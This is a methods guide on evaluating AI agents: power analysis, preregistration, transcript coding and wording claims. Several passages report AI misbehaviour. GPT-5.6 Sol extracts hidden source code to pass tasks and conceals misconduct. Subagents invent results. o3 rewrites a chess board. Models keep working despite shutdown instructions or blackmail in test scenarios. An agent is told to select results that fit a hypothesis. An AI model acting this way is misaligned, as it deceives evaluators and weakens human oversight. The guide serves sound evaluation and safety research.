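The team could have learned before spending any money that 50 tasks with one run each were too few. Suppose the tool really turns failure into success on 24% of tasks and success into failure on 10%, as in the results. With 50 tasks, the test would detect the difference only about one time in three. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need roughly 140 tasks. This calculation, called a power analysis, requires a guess about the size of the effect, but trying a few plausible guesses would have been enough to reveal the problem.

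The entry on pilots also helps prevent an inflated result. The team chose the best of eight wordings on ten separate tasks, so the 50 main tasks played no part in the choice. If the team had tried the wordings on the main tasks and kept the winner, the 34% problem would have returned.

### Where registration falls in a project

A template tells researchers what to write but not how it fits with the rest of their work. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for a whole evaluation project. It has six phases:

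1. Goals and objectives
2. Evaluation design, including the choice of analysis
3. Project plan, which ends with the registration
4. Data collection, which begins with the setup and pilots
5. Data analysis
6. Conclusions and review, which ends with the final report

The first phase separates the project's purpose from its technical objectives. The purpose of the memory experiment might be to decide whether to include the tool in a product, while the technical objective is to estimate a difference in success rates to within a certain margin. A team that doesn't define the purpose may measure the difference precisely and only then realize that the decision depended on cost.

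Evaluators register the plan at step 3.2, either publicly or privately. Private registration makes sense for a security test whose details might help attackers, and the evaluators can still share the plan with a review board or another trusted party. At step 6.4 they file the final report with the original plan, listing and explaining every departure from it. Carro and colleagues also suggest keeping the documents in a version-control system such as GitHub, which dates each change.

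The protocol leaves more room for changes than Vaccaro's template. Its pilots come after registration, so evaluators may revise the design once they have seen some outputs. Under step 5.1, they also look for unexpected patterns in the full data and adjust the analysis plan. Adjusting the plan can be sensible, for example if the data violate an assumption of the planned test, but it also lets evaluators make choices based on the results, which registration is supposed to reveal. Evaluators should therefore record, for each change, whether they had already seen the results.

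Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) show how to record a change well in *Preregistration in practice*. They compared registered and unregistered psychology studies, and had registered their own plan. During the analysis, they realized one planned comparison was unfair because some registered studies had predicted no effect. They left those predictions out, explained why, and reported the result both ways. The p-value was 0.96 with the change and 0.98 without it, so readers can see that the change made no difference.

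The team running the memory experiment could keep the same kind of record. If it discovers that the grader rejects correct answers on three tasks, it would record the date, whether it had already compared the two conditions, and the counts with and without those tasks.

Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six cases, including a test of a customer-service agent. Five apply it after the fact to published evaluations, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that people can fill in the protocol for quite different projects, but they can't show that using it improves evaluations. The team advises against using it for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. They recommend it mainly for audits, external reviews and high-stakes decisions, where outsiders need to trust the result.

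### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Registration is weaker when the model is already available, because a researcher can run the experiment in private, find a configuration that gives the desired result, and only then register it. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with rules for which future models qualify, and run the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model wasn't available when they registered the procedure, they can't have tuned the procedure to it.

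When a language model labels data, for example by judging from food diaries whether people ate less, researchers can reword the prompt or change the output format until the labels support their hypothesis. This is a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant.

To measure how often such a manipulation would survive, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect. In one, models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so none should be AI-written, and the team counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer calories about half the time, so a configuration counted as a successful hack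 if it chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. The configurations varied the wording, examples, sampling settings and number of items per prompt. Whenever a configuration produced a hack on one model, the team checked whether it also did so on the next model released. In the review task, the hack did not recur in 17 of 23 cases, or 73.9% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%). In the diary task, it did not recur in 32 of 44 cases, or 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%).

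These rates are less impressive when compared with a baseline. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the 53% threshold. If success on one model gave no information about the next, about 76% of the hacks would fail to carry over, which is close to what the team found. Most of the diary hacks therefore look like chance fluctuations. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 184 combinations reached that. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but as a result, little can be learned from the diary results about hacks that would pass a significance test.

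The review task contains better evidence of real manipulation, and that evidence is less favorable to the method. Only 23 of 197 usable combinations (12%) reached the threshold, so if hacks carried over only by chance, 88% would be expected to fail on the next model. In fact 74% failed, which suggests that some hacks persist. One prompt that presented ten reviews at once produced false positives on three successive releases: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

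#### The registered run

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered their study on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had produced hacks on the previous model, GPT 5.4, failed on Grok 4.20.

This result departs from the plan because it uses GPT 5.4, which had come out shortly before the registration but wasn't on the registered list of earlier models. The team discloses this in a footnote and says that it doesn't affect the confirmatory analysis. But all seven hacks come from GPT 5.4, so it does affect the count. With GPT 5.3, the last model on the list, the published results would give five failures out of five. The departure therefore didn't make the method look better, and in any case both samples are tiny.

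#### Costs and limits

The team tested whether the safeguard blocked true findings along with false ones. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next qualifying model. But waiting without registering offers little protection, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations.

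Agent experiments raise problems that these labeling tasks don't. A new model may need changes to the scaffold, and the researchers would have to specify in the plan which changes are allowed. The model may also solve nearly all the tasks, so no tool could improve its score by much. And if the researchers want to know whether a memory tool helps one particular model, they have to test that model rather than its successor. The method suits claims that should hold across models, such as "memory tools help agents on long tasks". A failure on the next model would at least show that such a claim is too broad.

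### Whether registration works

Most jurisdictions require clinical trials to be registered. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry that opened in 2000, holds more than half a million entries. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration, cites evidence from clinical trials and epidemiology that the practice reduces false positives. But regulators often have to approve a trial's plan, so the evidence from medicine may not apply to fields where registration is voluntary and nobody checks the plan.

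Psychology is a closer comparison and has more detailed figures. The largest difference is for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 standard articles. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles.

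Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose to submit different kinds of studies in each format. Scheel and colleagues cautiously suggest that less publication bias, less inflation of the false-positive rate, or both plausibly contribute. Neither effect depends on registration alone, because in a registered report reviewers can also improve the plan, and researchers don't need a positive result to get published.

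Ordinary preregistration has no such guarantee, and its record is mixed. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and cites three papers, including the study by Scheel and colleagues. Another of the three, *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019), found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered psychology studies, compared with 0.36 in those that were not preregistered.

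The third paper, by van den Akker and colleagues, found neither difference. They matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and excluded registered reports. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The mean effect size was smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 compared with 0.36), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

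Preregistration may still affect bias. The estimate for effect sizes was too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups, which could have hidden a difference. For preregistered studies, they took the first result for each registered hypothesis. The other studies had no list of hypotheses, so the researchers counted almost every result, including minor ones that were probably less likely to be positive. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in general, which makes any difference hard to attribute to registration itself.

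Van den Akker and colleagues found clear differences in planning between preregistered studies and others. Of the preregistered studies, 55% included a power analysis, compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 in preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Preregistered studies took no longer to get through review. Van den Akker and colleagues also summarize an earlier comparison by Toth and colleagues, in which 43% of preregistered studies had a rule for when to stop collecting data, compared with only 2% of others.

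More recently, *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies of how brain measurements relate to psychological traits. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration, and 21 of those (80.8%) reported at least one significant association, compared with 97.1% of the other 489. The two groups had similar sample sizes. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two rates would have been about the same if four more of the 26 had reported a significant association.

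These studies support registered reports more strongly than ordinary preregistration, and the evidence that these practices improve planning is stronger than the evidence that they reduce bias. None of the studies involves AI agents. For a team planning an agent experiment, the most dependable benefit is probably finding out before the first run that there are too few tasks, as a power analysis would have shown for the 50 tasks in the memory example.

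Registration also depends on researchers following the plan and readers comparing it with the paper. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their rule on agreement between coders and disclosed that they broke it, so readers can judge how much the lapse matters.

### Objections to registering

Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as stand-ins for people, doubt that preregistration has much value "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". In traditional research, studies are expensive, so researchers can't try many. When runs are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and a registered run has no special status. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make registration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of specifications without anyone noticing. She points out that reviews of published studies are also easy to redo, yet researchers widely endorse registering them.

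Vaccaro has the stronger argument if readers see only the final specification. But if the runs really cost a dollar, researchers can run every reasonable specification and publish all the results, rather than just registering one. When agent runs are expensive, few people will repeat them, and planning errors cost more.

Dishonest researchers can still search first and register afterwards. Vaccaro addresses this with the pilot history, shared outputs, and a signed statement that data collection hasn't begun. A researcher can falsify the history and the statement, but these would be specific false claims that logs or colleagues might expose. Carro and colleagues add that outside reviewers can require small changes to the plan, which makes it hard to register a study that is already finished. Waiting for the next model offers stronger protection because it doesn't rely on an honest account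 of the pilots. However, a researcher could still register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations and that OSF makes registrations public after a set period.

Registration limits only what researchers can present as a prediction, so they can still report unexpected findings. Much of what people learn from agents is unexpected, which is why some researchers worry that registration will discourage discovery. The memory team could still report its finding about long documents as exploratory, and the finding will be more convincing if the team replicates it in a registered test on new tasks. Purely exploratory projects don't need a registration, as long as researchers report them as exploratory.

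Any single registered specification is somewhat arbitrary. A result for one model, one prompt and one scaffold may not hold for others, however carefully the team planned it. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of specifications and a rule for combining them. The memory team could commit to testing three models with two scaffolds each, and to calling the effect general only if the tool helps in all six combinations. This takes six times as many runs as testing one combination. A team that can't do that many can still register a single specification, but it should then limit its claim to that specification.

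The code that machine-learning researchers often publish leaves out the specifications they dropped, though they may feel that publishing it is enough. Reviewers could search for alternatives themselves, but Vaccaro doubts that many will, given their deadlines and the cost of running models. The original team already knows what it tried, so it can report it with almost no effort.

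## Deciding what the results and transcripts show

A registered plan specifies how to count a refusal and which test to run, but researchers still have to work out what happened in the runs. They do this by checking what the scores counted as success, reading the transcripts and choosing between explanations. Two careful researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data.

### What counts as success

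An agent can pass a task's tests by finding the expected answer in a file it wasn't meant to open. Researchers can score that run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. The choice hardly matters if this happens once in a hundred runs, but for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the choice changed the result more than twentyfold.

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In June 2026, it published three estimates of the model's time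 horizon.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimate of 11.3 hours measures what the model completes within the rules. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The estimate of over 270 hours includes any solution that gets past the grader. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

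The choice also affects comparisons between companies. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success multiplies Sol's estimate and would change that ranking.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, but OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and also had to approve the post. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

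Most teams should define cheating before the runs, search for it equally hard in every condition, and report the result under the other counting rules too. The report should also include the prompts and the exact task instructions, because METR believes these can affect how often a model cheats.

### Choosing which transcripts to read

The memory experiment produced 100 transcripts, few enough to read in full. When a study has thousands of runs, the team has to read a sample. If it reads only the runs that looked strange, it will find strange behavior but won't know how common it is. The team can avoid this by drawing transcripts at random from each group of runs (solved and unsolved, with the tool and without it).

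A small random sample can miss an uncommon behavior entirely. If a behavior occurs in 5% of runs, a sample of 20 transcripts has a 36% chance of containing no case of it, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. A team that finds no cheating in 60 random transcripts can therefore say that the agent probably cheats in fewer than about 5% of runs, provided the people reading them would recognize cheating.

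A sample of transcripts should include successful runs. An agent may ignore error messages in most of its failed runs, but this explains little about the failures if it ignores them just as often in the successful runs.

### Writing the coding rules

Coding a transcript means labeling it according to written rules. Suppose the team wants to know how many of the 45 failed runs in the memory experiment failed because the agent "gave up early". That is a poor label because it suggests a state of mind and leaves each reader to decide what "early" means. Two strangers could mostly agree on which runs fit a more specific rule, such as "The agent submitted its answer with at least half its steps unused, and its last test had failed or it had run no test."

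A rule can also be so broad that nearly anything satisfies it. Kirgis and colleagues list poor resource awareness among the reasons their research agents failed. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 left more than half of their $3,000 budgets unspent, while an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Both are bad planning, and the team describes the difference. But if overspending and underspending both count, the label would fit nearly all unsuccessful agents, so finding it in every run is weak evidence of a shared fault.

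The team should develop the labeling rules using practice transcripts and finalize them before the real labeling begins. Two people then label each transcript without seeing each other's labels, the score or the experimental condition.

Hiding the condition from readers is difficult when transcripts from different conditions look different. In the memory experiment, any call to the memory tool reveals the condition. The team can delete those calls, but the agent may still mention its notes. The team can test the blinding by asking readers to guess the condition of each transcript. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the team should report that the blinding failed.

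### Measuring agreement between readers

Suppose the team ignored this advice and used the label "gave up early" anyway. Readers A and B coded all 45 failed runs.

| | B: gave up early | B: didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gave up early | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| A: didn't | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 23 | 22 | 45 |

A and B agreed on 33 of the 45 runs, or 73%. A labeled 25 runs "gave up early" and B labeled 23. If they had assigned the label at random at those rates, they would both have applied it to 28.4% of runs and both withheld it from 21.7%, so they would have agreed on 50.1%.

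Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

κ = (0.733 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.47

Agreement between these readers was a little less than halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). For comparison, Gringras and Salahshoor had set a minimum of 0.80 in their audit. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 45 runs, and its rough 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.72.

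The team could fairly write: "Both readers judged that the agent gave up early in 18 of the 45 failed runs, and at least one reader did in 30." It should report the kappa as well. It shouldn't write that the agent gave up early in most failed runs. Each reader counted just over half, but only 40% of the runs got that label from both. The labels are also too unreliable to support a claim about any of the 12 disputed runs.

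Comparing the two conditions would be riskier still. Suppose the labels break down like this:

| | With the tool (19 failed runs) | Without the tool (26 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: gave up early | 12 (63%) | 13 (50%) |
| Reader B: gave up early | 9 (47%) | 14 (54%) |

According to A, the agent gave up more often with the tool, but according to B, it gave up less often. The comparison would be unfair even if they agreed, because the failed runs in the two conditions come from partly different tasks. The agent failed 14 tasks in both conditions, 12 only without the tool and 5 only with it. The team could compare only the 14 shared tasks, or label all 100 runs.

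Kappa can be low even when two readers agree on most runs, if one label is very common. For example, if both readers label 39 of 45 runs "gave up early", and each gives that label to 3 runs that the other doesn't, they agree on 87% of the runs. But given how often each uses the label, they would be expected to agree on 88% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. A paper that includes the full table of both readers' labels lets others check whether a low kappa has this cause.

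After coding, the readers can discuss the 12 disputed runs and settle on a final label for each. That improves the labels, but agreement after discussion isn't independent, so the report should give the kappa calculated before the discussion. If the discussion leads to a better rule, the readers need to test it on transcripts neither of them has seen. In this experiment, that means new runs.

Two readers can agree on a label and both be wrong. If they share an assumption, they will make the same mistake, and so may two copies of a language model that the team uses to save time.

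### Forecasts and a long log review

Kirgis and colleagues had to interpret a small number of very large runs in their study of research agents. They used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which a paper's own authors grade an agent's attempt at their question. The agent can't look up the answer, because the paper is unpublished, and the graders have spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is less dependable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

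One research question was whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. The team intervened to fix a scaffold bug, extend the original 120-hour deadline by a day, and ask for more readable drafts. On a six-point scale, the human authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. The five runs also included two earlier pilots and a check on the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

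Before the experiments, the team asked 12 collaborators what they expected. The collaborators knew the setup but not the research questions. One skipped the question about specific failures, so some counts are out of 11.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the authors give at least a weak accept? | Median probability 30% | Both authors rejected the papers |
| Will the agent meet a more moderate standard? | Median probability 60% | A few findings interested the authors, but neither paper answered its question |
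| Will it take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 said yes | It did |
| Will it get stuck in errors it can't resolve? | 9 of 11 expected this | It resolved every technical problem but one |
| Will it p-hack or report results selectively? | 7 of 11 expected this | The log review didn't find this |
| Will it misreport or lie about an experiment? | 4 of 11 expected this | Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught each case |

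These forecasts make it harder to claim afterwards that the agents' engineering skill was no surprise, since 9 of 11 collaborators had expected technical errors to stop the agents. They also show where the questions were too vague. An agent could meet the "moderate" standard by answering its question in a novel and defensible way, or just by impressing the reviewer. The researchers were impressed by the literature reviews and by how the agents handled the experiments, so it is debatable whether the agents met the standard.

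Whether the agents p-hacked also depends on the definition used. The team looked for reward hacking, which it defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. It found instead that the agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the results were negative. But some collaborators felt that settling too soon on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, and one of the human graders, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The log review is good evidence that the agents didn't hide or falsify results, but weaker evidence that they made their analytical choices without regard to the results, which is what many people mean by avoiding p-hacking.

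Africa and a coauthor on the personality paper were also among the twelve forecasters. People who predict an outcome and later help judge it may see what they expected. The team could have avoided this by keeping forecasters and graders separate, though few people know these research questions well enough to grade the work.

#### Disclosing what the team believed

Some of the core team are known for doubting runaway self-improvement, and the finding that agents can't do open-ended research fits those doubts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their beliefs could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results, and that they may have more readily noticed failures that fit their expectations.

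To guard against this, the team gave the agents generous budgets, added prompts to correct failures seen in the pilots, and recruited coauthors with different views. These measures mostly protect the setup, since they make it harder to claim that the team arranged for the agents to fail. They give less protection when people read the logs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the core team, says that the team spent over a hundred hours reading them. The readers knew that the papers had failed, and the study does not report how often independent readers assigned the same cause.

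The disclosure is still useful because it tells outsiders which direction to check. The team released the logs for the personality paper but withheld the detailed logs for the alarm paper because the human version wasn't yet public. It also wants people who disagree with it to join the core team for later studies. That would help more than disclosure, because a sceptical colleague can object to an interpretation before it reaches the draft.

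### Listing rival explanations

The coauthors agreed on much of what the agents did. In the personality run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. In the alarm run, it tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and never looked for another, although 110 hours remained. But the coauthors disagreed about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or an early fixation.

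These explanations can all fit the same log. The team can choose between them by working out what should happen in a new run if each were true. The following are tests the team could try next, along with two explanations in which the model isn't at fault.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | A test that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of creativity | The agent's ideas became narrower as it discarded each one | Supply a list of good approaches. If the agent drops those after weak tests too, a shortage of ideas wasn't the main problem. |
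| Poor reasoning | After a few signals failed, the agent concluded that none could work | Show a fresh copy the evidence and the conclusion. If it spots the leap, it can reason well enough to avoid it. |
| Early fixation | The agent never restarted, although it had the tools to do so | Give a fresh copy the failed results without the history. If it continues the same way, the history wasn't the cause. |
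| Task design | The agent had to submit a paper and couldn't abstain | Let the agent report that it found nothing. |
| Scaffold faults | A bug forced 14 restarts in the alarm run and 5 in the personality run | Repeat the run in a different scaffold. |

The study contains some evidence on two of these explanations. A reviewing subagent that saw only the finished alarm paper objected that six failed statistics didn't establish that no method could work. The human grader made nearly the same objection. The system could therefore recognize the faulty step, but the main agent still left it in. This is evidence against a simple inability to reason, and for fixation or poor judgment about which criticisms matter. The run in Codex reproduced most of the failures, so the OpenClaw bug is unlikely to be the main cause, but this was a single run and it also used a different model.

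None of the study's five runs succeeded, so the study can't show that the failures it lists separate bad research runs from good ones. Human researchers also settle on ideas too early and sometimes publish good papers anyway.

Seven of the twelve collaborators had predicted that if the agents failed, the cause would be a lack of creativity and judgment, and the paper reached that conclusion. They may have been right, or the prediction may have made that label come to mind first when people read the logs. Two readers could help distinguish these explanations by coding the logs blind, with "creativity", "reasoning" and "fixation" each defined by observable behavior.

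### Attributing motives to an agent

Researchers who say that an agent fixated on an idea are describing a pattern in its work. They claim more when they say that it lied, schemed or wanted to avoid shutdown. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines such claims in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, and two of its members also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

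"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many researchers took this as evidence of language, though they had no count of how often she produced meaningless pairs of signs. Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his analysis, funders withdrew from the field.

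Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research repeats four mistakes of earlier research on ape language: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attributes beliefs and desires to models in ways the results don't justify. Their best-known example is a report that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived him to get past a test for bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

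In another study, models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves could just as well be bad ones.

In shutdown experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. A simple control proposed for these experiments is to give the model an equally contradictory pair of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the original result shows how models handle conflicting instructions and is little evidence of self-preservation.

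#### The reply

Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and worked on several of the criticized papers, replied in a personal capacity, welcoming the critique and agreeing with much of it. His strongest point is that the need for controls depends on the purpose of the experiment. If researchers want to know how likely a model is to misbehave, controls are essential, because anyone can get a model to misbehave by asking it to. If they want to know whether a model is capable of something, one sufficiently sophisticated example may be enough. If they are testing a claim that a model always follows its rules, one violation disproves the claim, even without a control group.

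This answers part of the criticism. A single case of blackmail in an artificial scenario can refute the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, but it can't support the claim that the model tends to blackmail people, and Hubinger doesn't say that it does. Readers often mistake such a case for evidence of a tendency. He thinks it is often unfair to blame researchers for this, because they can't easily predict how the public will react.

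Hubinger disagrees outright with Summerfield and colleagues about the language used to describe models. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. He accepts the comparison, but argues that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe those characters' beliefs and desires. The default assistant, he adds, is the character that most users meet. He also argues that papers without such language would be much harder for ordinary readers to understand and no more scientific.

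The two sides are closer than this suggests, because both views lead to the same experiments. Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers can't avoid all mental terms, and they say an agent deceives only if it gives false information while holding an accurate version itself. Researchers can test for this, for example by asking the agent for the same fact when it has no reason to mislead. On Hubinger's view, a claim about a character's desires holds only where the model plays that character, so researchers have to vary the prompt and the scenario to find out how far the claim extends. A report can use a word like "deceived" if it also states what the agent did and which simpler explanation the team ruled out.

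Hidden reasoning makes a model's motives harder to establish. Summerfield and colleagues call a model's written reasoning suggestive but incomplete evidence of its intentions, since it may reflect only part of the process that produced the answer, though some researchers treat it as a direct view of those intentions. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly overtly, which gave METR some reassurance because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. Better behavior and better concealment can produce the same transcripts, and METR states that it would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to distinguish them.

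Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of a danger shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence for it. They are replying to people who think the stakes are high enough to accept weaker evidence of scheming. A company can still restrict a model as a precaution because of an ambiguous transcript, while describing the transcript as ambiguous.

### From estimates to a verdict

After the analysis, someone has to decide whether the results support the hypothesis. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that this step can go wrong even when the numbers barely change. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the full task 20 times, from planning the analysis to writing a conclusion, using survey data that 73 human teams had analyzed in an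 earlier study.

In a second set of 20 runs per agent, the researchers also told each agent to try other defensible analyses and select the results that best fit the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, normal prompt | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, normal prompt | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
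| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% to 90% support, while its estimates moved by about seven percentage points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Twenty runs can't rule out a modest real shift in the estimates, but a shift that small wouldn't justify the change in verdicts. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction did almost nothing.

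Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the normal prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the instruction to seek support for the hypothesis, 8 of 20 plans contained one. In at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

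Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Of the 18 runs that reached a verdict of support, at most 12 had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have reached that verdict. Under the normal prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Writing down a rule therefore offered little protection once the agent had been told which answer to find. The drop in the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan, from 10 to 2, may explain more. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary it used, then chose a looser rule over the test its main analysis called for.

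The experiment covers only one research question, and Codex hardly responded. Claude Code was following an explicit instruction, so its verdicts don't show that it would favor a hypothesis unprompted. When the researchers only stated their own belief that immigration reduces support for social policy, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 and Codex's from 3 to 4, which could easily be chance. However, a companion paper, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), reports that subtle framing in a prompt can also push agents towards searching for confirmation.

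People's conclusions can differ from what their estimates suggest too. Among the 73 human teams, none of which had been told which answer to find, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

A team that uses a language model to analyze its runs should check the prompt as carefully as the output. Asking the model to "Find evidence that the memory tool helped" can lead it to read the same 100 transcripts differently than asking it to "For each run, record whether the agent used its notes and what it did next". The team should also separate the verdict from the analysis by having someone who hasn't seen the draft conclusion apply the registered rule to the final numbers. In the memory experiment, this takes a minute and shows that the experiment didn't establish a difference.

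## Wording a claim to match the evidence

A team can apply its decision rule correctly and still publish a misleading sentence. The memory experiment didn't establish a difference, but 31 solved tasks against 24 looks like a gain, and the draft still reads "Memory makes agents more capable." The team can build a better sentence in five steps:

1. State what happened. The agent solved 31 of the 50 tasks with the memory tool and 24 without it.
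2. Attach the size of the difference and its uncertainty. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 30.
3. Name the model and settings. The team tested model-x-2026-08-01 in version 2.3 of its own scaffold.
4. Mark the analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. If the team registered this comparison as its primary test, it is confirmatory.
5. Add only those limits that could change the reader's conclusion. Here, the agent had one run per task in each condition.

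### Calculating the difference and its uncertainty

Because the agent attempted the same tasks with and without the tool, the calculation depends only on the 12 tasks where the agent did better with the tool and the 5 where it did worse.

Difference = (12 − 5) / 50 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

The standard error estimates how much this difference would vary by chance if the team repeated the experiment on other tasks of the same kind.

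Standard error = √(12 + 5 − (12 − 5)² / 50) / 50 = √16.02 / 50 ≈ 0.080

For an approximate 95% interval, the team goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

Interval = 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.080, or about −0.02 to 0.30

The results are therefore compatible with the tool having any effect from lowering the success rate by 2 points to raising it by 30. If the team overlooked the pairing and treated the two success rates as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would be wider, from −5 to 33. Both intervals account only for chance variation, not for a faulty grader or a different model.

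The exact McNemar test treats those 17 tasks as coin tosses, which can come out in 2¹⁷ = 131,072 ways. Of these, 9,402 have at least 12 heads. The team doubles that number to include equally uneven splits against the tool.

p = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

### From the draft to a supported claim

Put together, the five steps give this:

> In a registered test on 50 tasks, model-x-2026-08-01 in our scaffold solved 31 tasks with a memory tool and 24 without it, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 30, exact McNemar p = 0.14). With one run per task in each condition, the experiment didn't establish that the tool changes the success rate.

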